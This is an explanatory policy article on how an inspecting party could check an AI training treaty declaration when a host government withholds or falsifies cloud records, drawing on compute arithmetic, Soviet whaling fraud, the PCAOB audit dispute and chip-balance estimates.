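# Checking AI treaty declarations when a government falsifies or withholds cloud records

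## What an AI treaty declaration would contain and where cloud records fit

In an AI treaty declaration, a government would tell its treaty partners how much AI computing power is on its territory and how the owners and renters of that power have used it. As of December 2026, no government files one because no treaty limits the training of AI models, but researchers have drafted such treaties in some detail. A government that signed one would have to report its AI chips, data centers and large training runs, and whoever received the report would have good reason to doubt it.

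The reporting state is the *host government*, because the data centers are in its territory and its laws bind the companies that run them. The *inspecting party* is the other treaty state, or the international body, that tests the declaration. Any state, including the United States and China, could be in either role.

### Chips, data centers and training runs

An AI chip is a processor specialized for doing many multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of an AI model's work. The best-known is Nvidia's H100. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, units of capacity equal to one H100, before adding them up. They measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), counting each multiplication or addition as one. At its peak, an H100 performs about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second.

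Chips sit in servers, and a fast network joins the servers into a cluster that can work on a single job. A data center is a building that houses one or more clusters and supplies them with electricity and cooling. Data centers are so expensive to build that many AI developers instead rent computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Alibaba. Some of the largest developers run their own data centers, which makes the distinction between provider and customer less clear. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) counts a company such as Meta, which mostly uses its computing power itself, as a provider too. Otherwise a developer could escape the rules by running its own data centers.

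Developers use the chips mainly for training and inference. *Training* creates a model or changes an existing one by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, as software processes a large amount of data. *Inference* runs the finished model for users, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips can do both, so a cluster can switch from serving customers to training a new model without changing how the building looks from outside.

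Training a leading model takes far more arithmetic than one chip can do in a useful time. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed would need almost 800 years for 10^25 FLOP. Developers therefore split the job among thousands of chips, which run for weeks or months and constantly exchange intermediate results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines "large-scale" use as thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and reports that the leading developers were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. A treaty can check for computing on this scale because ten thousand AI chips need a building, a power supply and a seller. Electricity has too many other uses to be the main thing a treaty counts, and a stored algorithm takes up almost no space.

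### Where matters stand

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which sees human extinction as a real prospect if anyone builds AI much smarter than people. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

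In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI models signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research carried out by AI systems. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies. Its own, more concrete recommendations include a fully verifiable data center, joint preparation of verification measures with China, and work by US intelligence agencies on monitoring AI computing unilaterally.

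At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the elements he named include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, but not a limit on training. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants the framework within a year, with credible oversight, but he leaves office at the end of December and a successor will have to press for it. In September, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quoted him as warning that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve anything.

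The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have agreed on less. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported a September agreement on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November. Late that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Neither agreement covers the size of training runs. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on the two countries' past cooperation to explore how far they could cooperate on checking each other's AI commitments.

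### From FLOP to chips

Most concrete proposals rely on a *training threshold*, a number of FLOP above which the treaty forbids a training run or requires permission for it. One formula converts this number into an amount of hardware.

**FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds**

*Utilization* is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so the figure is always well below 100%. Heim and colleagues assume 34% in one example and Scher and colleagues 50% in their cost estimates; 40% is a fair middle value. Take 10,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and run them for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

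10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula also gives the number of chips a developer needs to reach a compute total in a set time. Reaching 10^27 FLOP takes about 320,000 H100-equivalents in 90 days but only about 79,000 in a year, so a government that can wait has fewer chips to hide.

A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The figure of 10^15 is for 16-bit arithmetic, and an H100 does less precise 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, the same 10,000 chips would perform about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, two and a half times the first answer. An estimate of what a cluster could have done therefore has a sizeable margin of error even if nobody has lied.

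In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification and found that four set thresholds. One is the treaty text by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table gives the thresholds for these three as Koopmanschap and Barten list them. Its last two columns apply the formula at 40% utilization.

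| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Permission or monitoring from (FLOP) | H100-equivalents to reach the ban in 90 days | In one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | about 320 | about 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | about 3,200 | about 790 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 320,000 | about 79,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 320,000 | about 79,000 |

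The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low threshold, which would have prohibited training models that were already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP).

The choice of computing threshold probably matters more to an inspecting party than anything else in the treaty. Breaking a ban at 10^27 operations takes an industrial complex, while breaking one at 10^24 takes about 80 chips running for a year, or about ten ordinary eight-chip servers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, finding hidden computing capacity is the first part of verification to fail. They expect the threshold to keep falling because better algorithms get the same capability from less computing.

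Scher and colleagues try to close the gap with a second rule, which forbids groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. By the formula, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the rule protects the ban. It does much less to protect the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, where approval and monitoring are supposed to begin, because the same chips would pass it in about 18 days.

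Miotti and colleagues add a cap on processing speed of 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre adds one of 10^20. The lower cap equals the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. A developer who stayed within it would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so in practice the speed cap would constrain developers long before the cap on total compute did.

### What the declaration would list

Baker and colleagues divide the contents of a declaration into facts about who owns large clusters and facts about how those clusters are used. In their scheme, the companies that own or use the chips report these facts. In a treaty between states, the host government would collect the reports and be responsible for them.

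An AI treaty declaration would list each site, the number and type of chips there, and who owns them. A registry of individual chips would make the list easier to check, though Baker and colleagues do not think it strictly necessary. The declaration would also list every large training run: who carried it out, on which chips, between which dates, and how many FLOP it took. For example, an entry might record one site with 10,000 H100s, one developer, 90 days, and a single training run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the treaty requires permission in advance, the declaration would also include planned runs.

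Baker and colleagues would also want access to the material behind each entry, including the trained model's weights, the training data and the code. Companies will not hand these to a foreign inspector, and the scheme does not require them to. Instead, secure features inside the chips, or computers whose security both sides have confirmed, would examine the material and reveal little more than whether it complied with the treaty. Much of this technology still needs development. A list of sites is less sensitive, and the United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. An early AI treaty would probably get a list of chips and sites well before it got reliable detail on their use.

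### What cloud records add

Cloud records are a provider's records of who rented which chips, for how long and for what kind of work. Providers keep much of this information even without a treaty, because they need it to bill customers and keep their machines running. Heim and colleagues reviewed what providers collect, partly by interviewing them. Providers know the customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, what hardware the customer requested and how many hours it was in use. They generally also track electricity consumption and the traffic between servers, and some measure how busy each chip is. They normally cannot see the customer's code and data, because their systems are designed to prevent it.

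Chips and hours are two of the four terms in the formula, and the chip's data sheet gives a third, peak speed. If the fourth, utilization, is unknown, an analyst can set it to 100% to get an upper limit that doesn't depend on the customer's own account. For example, a customer who rented 10,000 H100s for 90 days cannot have done more than about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic.

The kind of work is harder to determine because, without the code, it has to be inferred. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, moves data among them in regular patterns, and exchanges relatively little data with the internet. Serving a model to the public depends on a constant flow of requests and answers. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably recognize large training runs from such traces, but warn that this gets harder when a customer tries to disguise the work.

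Cloud providers' records give an inspecting party a second source to compare with the declaration. If the declaration describes a 90-day run but the provider billed the developer for 180 days on the same chips, half of the rented time needs an explanation. This method has gaps even when everyone keeps honest records. A developer can split work among several providers, so someone must combine their records to see all of it. A company that owns its data centers can only provide its own records.

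### Declared and undeclared use

An inspecting party needs to know whether the declared uses are described truthfully and whether there are any undeclared ones. Cloud records help much more with one of these questions than with the other.

A developer may describe a training run falsely, for example by calling it inference or reporting a third of the FLOP it took. An accurate entry can also reveal a violation, such as a run that the developer carried out without the required permission, hoping nobody would notice. Detailed rental records, if genuine, are close to ideal evidence of both false descriptions and violations.

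Undeclared use can happen on declared chips, when a listed cluster does work that is missing from the declaration. Rental records would expose that too. But it can also happen at an undeclared site, where the records are close to useless. The host government will not hand over records for a data center whose existence it denies, and a secret state facility may have no commercial provider or invoices.

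Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator exploits the weakest check, so excellent records at declared sites do not make up for poor detection of hidden ones. A violator can also combine unreported time on declared clusters with time on a small hidden one, keeping each part too small to attract attention. They suggest a buffer against this, for example by setting each check's limit at half of what the treaty allows overall.

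Heim and colleagues rated how easily a customer could falsify each kind of cloud record. Identity details are fairly easy to fake, while billing data are very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. This ranking makes sense for domestic regulation, where the customer is the suspect and the provider can act as a witness. Under a treaty, the suspect may be the host government, which licenses the provider's data centers and can prosecute its managers. It can also order them to withhold or rewrite the billing data.

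Baker and colleagues would require the provider and the host government to report violations, and would treat silence as a sign of complicity. But silence is incriminating only once someone else has found the violation. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. If the same ministry handled both the declaration and the cloud records, their agreement is weak evidence that either is true, so the inspecting party has to look for traces of computing that the host government does not control.

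## How a government could make providers hide or alter records

A host government can hide a training run in four ways and still file a declaration. It can refuse to show the cloud records on grounds of secrecy. It can hand over records with a customer or a job missing. It can list the job but describe forbidden training as permitted work. Or it can leave out a whole data center. These methods take different amounts of work and leave different traces, so an analyst has to know which one a given piece of evidence could expose.

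### Four forms of false declaration

Refusing to hand over records takes the least effort, because the government has no false story to keep consistent, and only a few officials and the provider's lawyers need to know the real reason. The refusal itself is a trace that everyone can see and date. It is not strictly a lie, but it leaves the rest of the declaration unsupported.

A provider that leaves a job out of its records has to account for the chip-hours in some other way. A cluster of 10,000 H100s that trains a model for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours. If the provider marks the chips as idle, the site's electricity use will be far too high for idle chips. If it assigns the hours to another customer, that customer's payments and accounts have to match. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the job is worth about $43 million, which would be hard to fabricate or hide. The provider's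 billing and operations managers and the developer's team would have to know about the false records. An accurate copy probably survives too, because engineers need to know which chips were running when one of them fails.

Describing the training as something else is much easier. The customer, chips, hours, payment and electricity can all be genuine, and only the label is false. The workload's behavior inside the data center, such as the traffic between chips, could reveal the false label, and so could the people who worked on the model.

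There may be many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed by the developers of well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably omit others who could notice something, such as data center technicians, but they also overstate the number of useful witnesses. Someone who cleaned training data knows that a model exists but not what the government told a foreign inspectorate about it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence. They also warn that automation could shrink the teams that develop models.

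A government that leaves a whole site out of its declaration does not need to forge cloud records, but it has to hide the site's chip purchases, construction, power supply, cooling and workforce. Builders and suppliers will know that the site exists, even if they do not know its purpose. Hiding the site better can require more accomplices. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data center, which satellites would miss but only a few companies have the experience to build.

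The table compares these four forms with four *independent signals*, which are evidence about computing that does not pass through the host government or its providers. "Yes" means the signal can contradict the declaration if the violation is large enough to measure.

| Form | Chip imports and purchases | Satellite images | Electricity and heat | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused records | No, but they limit how much computing the site could do | No, but they show that the site exists | No, but they show how busy it is | Yes, if someone describes the withheld work |
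| Omitted customer or job | No, the chips are declared | Rarely, for example if cooling runs at a supposedly idle site | Yes if the records show idle chips; no if they give the hours to someone else | Yes |
| Training described as permitted work | No | No | Rarely, because the total can be correct | Yes |
| Omitted site | Yes, as a shortage of declared chips | Yes, unless the building is disguised | Yes, unless other users mask the load | Yes |

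A false description is the hardest of the four to catch from outside, because only staff testimony can reliably contradict it. All four signals can expose an omitted site. A government with enough declared chips is therefore better off mislabeling a job than building a secret data center, unless inspectors can examine the work itself. This changes under treaty proposals with low thresholds, because most of the "yes" entries in the last row don't apply to a hidden cluster as small as 80 chips.

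If records go to a ministry before they reach the inspecting party, a few officials can edit them there while the provider's own copies stay accurate. Some governments have already considered collecting such records. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes a draft US rule of January 2024 that would have made cloud providers report foreign customers' large training runs to the Commerce Department, along with names, payment sources and internet addresses. The Trump administration later revoked the main order behind the rule.

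### What the law lets a government order

Chinese law has the broadest wording. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. The article does not mention false records or treaties. We infer that a ministry could use it to make Alibaba rewrite an invoice, because "intelligence work" could cover many activities and such an order would be hard to contest in a Chinese court.

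Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 is narrower, but a better basis for refusing to hand over data. It forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty inspectorate is neither a court nor a police force, so it is again an inference that the article would apply, though the Chinese authorities would decide that.

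In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress must renew every few years, lets the government direct communications providers to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad and to keep the operation secret. The FBI can also use a national security letter to demand basic customer and billing records from a communications provider and forbid it to reveal the demand. Providers can challenge both in court. Neither power authorizes an order to falsify anything, and a gag order hides the government's request rather than the customer's training run. Classifying the training run would probably hide it better, since employees with security clearances cannot lawfully describe secret government work to a foreign inspector.

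The First Amendment may also limit the US government's power to make providers falsify records. Lu argues that the government can probably require providers to report objective figures, such as processing power used or training time, but that forcing them to write decryption tools would probably be compelled speech. Forcing a provider to write a false invoice seems even more open to that objection. However, Lu's argument is about decryption, and a court can rule on an order only if someone brings a case.

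The United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 comes closest to letting a government change a provider's systems. A minister can issue a technical capability notice that requires an operator to build and maintain the means to carry out surveillance warrants, which can include removing encryption that the operator applied. A judicial commissioner has to approve the notice, and the operator may not disclose it without permission. An operator that can make such changes in secret could also alter a log, but the notice has to serve the Act's surveillance powers, which do not include deceiving a treaty partner.

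In all three countries, then, the government has some legal basis for ordering providers to stay silent, but none of these texts expressly allows it to order them to falsify records. That offers little protection if the government is willing to break a treaty, and none if the state owns the operator, as the Soviet Union owned its whaling fleets.

### Soviet whaling

The Soviet Union signed the 1946 whaling convention, which required members to respect catch limits and report the species, sex, length and location of the whales they killed. From 1948 the Soviet fleets largely ignored the rules and the state reported false figures. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) estimates that the fleets killed 534,119 whales and that the state did not report 178,726 of them, about a third.

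In the Antarctic, the Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpback whales but actually killed 48,721. It reported 4 southern right whales, a protected species, but killed 3,368. It also reported about 8,000 more fin whales than it had caught. Fin whales were mostly legal to hunt, so it probably added the extra ones to account for the oil and meat from illegal catches.

*Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) draws on secret reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists to describe how Soviet whaling fleets kept two sets of catch records. Crews and scientists recorded the catch accurately on board, in journals and on a card for each whale called a "whale passport", because researchers and administrators needed the true data. The state classified these records as secret. Daily or weekly, a whaling inspector and the Engineer of Whaling prepared a falsified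 version. They deleted protected whales or relabeled them as legal species, removed nursing mothers and calves, and added half a meter or a meter to the recorded length of whales just under the minimum. They left in a few violations to make the data look realistic. The Ministry of Fisheries in Moscow probably coordinated the fleets' figures before submitting them, since the combined catch had to fit the quota.

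The IWC required an inspector on every fleet, but this fleet's inspector worked for the ministry that ran the whaling. In a 1967 report, the inspectors described their main task as helping to meet the state's production targets and reducing violations. The fleet killed 132 right whales that season, and the inspectors imposed a fine for one of them.

Even the secret records were not always consistent. In 1968 the scientific and inspection reports of one fleet listed 133 bowhead whales, a protected species. The fleet's production report listed no bowheads and more fin and sei whales instead. Ivashchenko and colleagues find this odd, since the production report was also secret. The discrepancy shows that a false version is hard to confine to the people it is meant to deceive.

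Outsiders noticed many signs that the Soviet whaling reports were false. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was operating four Antarctic fleets, though two could easily have taken the 20% of the catch it had agreed to. Humpback populations off eastern Australia and New Zealand collapsed within a few years. The Soviets reported finding two research tags in a sperm whale and a fin whale, but scientists had fired both tags into humpbacks. Sidney Holt, one of three scientists whom the IWC had asked to assess the whale stocks, found the Soviet figures "all over the place". Catches per unit of effort and average whale lengths were falling steadily in other countries' data but not in the Soviet data. A Soviet fleet captain had also advised Holt not to spend too much time on the Soviet figures, and his group left most of them out of its analysis.

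Nobody formally accused the Soviet Union at the IWC. Ivashchenko and Clapham explain that other countries feared it would leave the agreement, and that the convention had no procedure for reporting another country's violations. Nobody guessed the scale of the misreporting either. The anomalies were enough to show that the figures were wrong, but not by how much. An AI treaty's inspecting party could easily end up in the same position.

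Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships in the mid-1950s, but the Soviet Union and other whaling countries delayed the scheme until 1972. A secret Soviet report had already calculated that the Antarctic fleets would lose 60% of their catch if observers were aboard, because those whales were killed illegally. The large-scale illegal catches stopped once observers came aboard, which is strong evidence for having inspectors on site.

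Smaller violations continued under a scheme in which Soviet ships carried Japanese observers and Japanese ships carried Soviet ones. Japan was buying Soviet whale meat at the time. Some observers looked away, and officers distracted others with food and vodka. Crews killed three minke whales and reported two larger ones. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, the fleets killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year, and needed to keep the observer off the deck for only about half an hour. *What's the catch?* notes that a single inspector could not be on deck 24 hours a day.

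The full story came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, made it public in November 1993 at a conference of marine mammal scientists in Texas. The rules had required the institutes to destroy the whale passports after a few months, but Dmitry Tormosov, a biologist and former inspector, had secretly kept more than 57,000 of them. They covered 15 years of one fleet's catches, and researchers used them to rebuild much of the true record. According to the foreword of *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (Berzin, 2008), former supporters of the illegal whaling destroyed much of the other evidence.

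The crews of seven factory fleets had seen the illegal catches, and their officers told them what to say if asked about the numbers. Alfred Berzin, the biologist who wrote the memoir, condemned the whaling in secret reports while working for the regional censorship office, where he made sure nothing leaked. Having many witnesses is therefore much weaker protection than it seems, at least in a state that controls publication and foreign travel.

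### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

Chinese authorities openly withheld records from American audit inspectors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, and it needs to see the firms' work papers, the documents behind an audit opinion. According to the law firm Orrick (2022), the two countries disputed access to Chinese firms for more than a decade.

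A good deal of money depended on those papers. Accounting Today's *PCAOB says it can't inspect firms in China, Hong Kong* reports that 15 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong had signed audit reports for 191 public companies in the 13 months to September 2021. In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) formally determined that the positions of the Chinese authorities kept it from fully inspecting such firms. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (2021), its acting chair said the board received strong cooperation everywhere else in the world.

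By then Congress had given the board leverage. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, three consecutive years of such determinations would lead to a ban on trading the affected companies' shares in the United States. The refusal counted toward the ban without proof that the audits were false, and this was the first of the three years. China softened its position in April 2022, and in August its securities regulator and finance ministry signed an agreement with the board.

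The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three conditions for complete access: the board alone chooses which firms and audits to examine, its inspectors see the full work papers and can keep what they need, and they can question everyone involved. The board then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They examined eight audits at two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and deliberately included types that China had previously treated as too sensitive, such as audits of large state-owned companies. They added one audit after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of field work. The Chinese authorities withheld nothing the inspectors asked for, and in December the board withdrew its determination.

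The inspectors found many potential deficiencies in the auditors' work, but the type and number were typical of a first inspection. Eight audits are a small sample, and the authorities had several months to prepare. Still, the result is more consistent with a government protecting its sovereignty and secrets in general than with one hiding a particular fraud.

The agreement has lasted, but the board has to reconsider access at least once a year. Its chairman went to China for the first time in October 2026 to watch inspections in Shanghai and meet regulators, while politicians in Washington were scrutinizing the deal more closely, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

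### Withholding compared with falsifying

A government's refusal to cooperate is easy to detect, but it doesn't necessarily mean the government is hiding a violation. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat non-cooperation as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors may, or make it a breach in its own right. How strongly a refusal suggests a violation depends on how often an honest government would also refuse.

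Suppose an inspecting party starts with a 10% suspicion that a government is cheating. If cheating governments refuse to provide records 60% of the time, and honest ones refuse 40% of the time to protect military or commercial secrets, a refusal raises the suspicion only to about 14%. Now suppose the treaty offers a way to check records without exposing secrets, so that honest governments refuse only 5% of the time while cheating ones still refuse 60% of the time. A refusal then raises the suspicion to about 57%. These percentages are made up, but they show why confidential checking methods matter even when a government declines to use them, because the government can no longer cite the need to protect secrets as its reason for refusing.

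A forgery is harder to detect than a refusal, but once someone proves it, few innocent explanations remain. Until then it does more harm, because people act on the false data, whereas after a refusal they at least know that data is missing. The Soviet Union reported that its North Pacific fleets were catching mostly male sperm whales when they were killing large numbers of undersized females. In response, the International Whaling Commission lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 meters to shift hunting from males to the smaller females, which were already being overhunted.

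Forged numbers can also show statistical oddities. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, compared true Soviet measurements of female sperm whales in the Southern Hemisphere with the lengths Japan reported for the same period. Before observers arrived, 2.8% of the Soviet whales reached the legal minimum length, while Japan reported that 98.5% of its whales did, most of them between 11.6 and 12.0 meters. An analyst could similarly look for declared training runs that bunch just below a treaty's threshold. This evidence would be weaker because developers choose the size of their runs, and an honest one may well plan to stay just under the limit.

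### What restrains a government

Foreign owners and staff make forgery harder. A cloud provider with its headquarters abroad may keep copies of its billing data there, and its managers answer to another country's courts. Whaling provides a little evidence for this. Norwegians sailed on the Soviet factory ship *Slava* for its first two Antarctic seasons, and according to Ivashchenko and colleagues, the illegal catches began only after those seasons. But a host government can keep outsiders away from the equipment. In mainland China, for example, Amazon and Microsoft have long offered their cloud services through local companies that operate the data centers.

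Foreign customers have their own invoices, which the host government cannot edit. These invoices are unlikely to expose a secret job directly, since its customer would probably be a domestic company or the state itself, but they can put an upper limit on its size. If foreign customers can document 60% of the chip-hours on the 10,000-chip cluster, only 40% remains for anything else. Assuming the chips run at 40% utilization, that cuts the largest possible hidden run over 90 days from 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^25. The method works only if the customers are willing to show their invoices and actually used the hours they paid for.

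A provider that forges records could also lose customers. Lu describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise customers control over their own data and use encryption to support that promise. Proof that a provider had falsified records on government orders would make customers doubt that promise, even if the provider never touched their files. Heim and colleagues think that even regulatory oversight of American providers could affect their sales abroad, including to foreign governments. The threat of losing access to US capital markets worked on China because China wanted its companies to stay listed. A state-run computing center with no outside customers has no sales to lose. Similarly, the Soviet whaling fleets did not have to make a profit.

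The remaining possibility is a leak. If a provider keeps accurate records for its own engineers, an employee can copy them, as Tormosov did, and a billing database is much easier to carry than his 57,000 cards. How soon anyone dares to use the copy depends largely on whether the treaty protects people who do. Delay matters because a forbidden training run can be over in 90 days, and Tormosov's cards became useful about 45 years after the illegal whaling began.

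## Counting the AI chips a country should have

A hidden data center still needs chips, and the companies that sold them have their own records of the sale. An inspecting party can use those records to build a *chip balance*, an estimate of the AI chips a country should hold, and compare it with the host government's declaration. If the declared number is much lower, some chips are probably at a site that the government left out.

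### The lines of the balance

**Chips in the country = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips − exports − retired chips**

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates the three positive lines for China. The table gives the article's estimates in H100-equivalents and adds who holds the evidence for each line.

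| Line | ChinaTalk's median (90% range) | Who holds the records | Can the host government falsify them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000) | Foreign sellers and customs services on both sides | Only its own customs records |
| Domestic production | 904,000 (560,000 to 1,100,000) | Domestic chip designers and factories | Yes |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (about 194,000 to 1,345,000) | Smugglers, buyers and foreign investigators | It can hide evidence at home but not abroad |
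| Exports | No estimate | Customs services on both sides | Only its own customs records |
| Retired chips | No deduction | The chips' owners | Yes |

The medians add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The total would be about 1.15 million if every line were at the bottom of its range and about 3 million if every line were at the top. The estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low, but the range for smuggling alone spans more than a million H100-equivalents.

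ChinaTalk also counts about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, which brings its total to 2.8 million. A companion article estimated how many chips China's models would require for training and serving, and reached nearly the same number. The similar results give some support to the total, but they don't help much with checking a treaty declaration, which covers the chips on a state's territory. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, for example, belong in Malaysia's balance.

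The type of chip matters as much as the number. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export controls, has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, a chip similar to the H100. According to ChinaTalk's figures, H20s make up about three-quarters of the AI chips that China bought legally but less than half of their computing power. A government that declared an H200 as an H20 would report the right number of chips but hide about 85% of that chip's speed.

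A treaty also has to specify the arithmetic precision at which countries declare computing capacity. An official's speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing at 1,590,000 petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. (One petaFLOP is 10^15 operations.) If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, not far below ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million. If he meant 8-bit arithmetic, it is only 0.8 million, and an analyst comparing the two figures would look for a million missing H100-equivalents that may not exist.

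Exports and retirements reduce the expected total, so a government with chips to hide would exaggerate both. The receiving country should have a matching record of any real export, unless the exporter smuggled the chips out. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. If they do, China holds fewer chips than its recorded imports suggest, and an honest declaration would look too low.

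Retiring a chip leaves no record abroad. ChinaTalk's count does not subtract burnt-out chips. Removing every A100 and A800, the oldest Nvidia chips in the count, would lower it by about 100,000 H100-equivalents, less than 6% of the chips in China. That is a small share of the national total, but those chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 290 days. An inspecting party would therefore be safer subtracting only chips whose remains it has seen.

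### Why the seller's records are stronger

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that factories in Taiwan package nearly all of them. Packaging joins the processor and its memory into a working unit. Most host governments therefore can't alter the first record of a chip. To falsify the import figures completely, they would need help from the designer, the packaging factory and Taiwan's customs service.

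In October 2026, the research organization Epoch AI published an explorer of AI chip imports, which it built using this bottleneck. The explorer combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share by number of chips is higher, about 18% according to 何, because China relies more on slower chips.

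A second way to count chips starts from company accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses each designer's reported revenue, chip prices, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many chips it has sold. Designers listed on a stock exchange risk prosecution if they misstate revenue, and they report it whether or not anyone signs an AI treaty.

An analyst can learn less from a sale about where the chip is now. Nvidia may record the revenue when it delivers the chip to a server assembler. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the finished server reaches its owner later, and that a cluster can take weeks or months more to start working. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes chips passing through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach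 a user. The chip designer knows its first customer well but may know nothing about the last one, and because it earns money from the sale, it has a reason not to ask who that is.

Chips in storage can also create a mismatch between imported and declared chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so this stock equals a third of ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China. Hong Kong has its own customs service. If an inspecting party counted those chips as Chinese imports but the declaration covered only mainland data centers, it would accuse an honest government of hiding them.

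### Host governments with their own chip industry

ChinaTalk attributes half of its total for chips inside China to domestic production, mostly by Huawei. It puts Huawei's output since early 2024 at about 600,000 Ascend 910B and 650,000 Ascend 910C chips, together about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The rest comes from at least nine other companies, with the chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu and the designer Cambricon among the largest. The estimates rely on company reports, and some of these companies will publish more when they go public. But a Chinese ministry could order them to publish less or falsify their figures, and no foreign seller would have records to contradict them.

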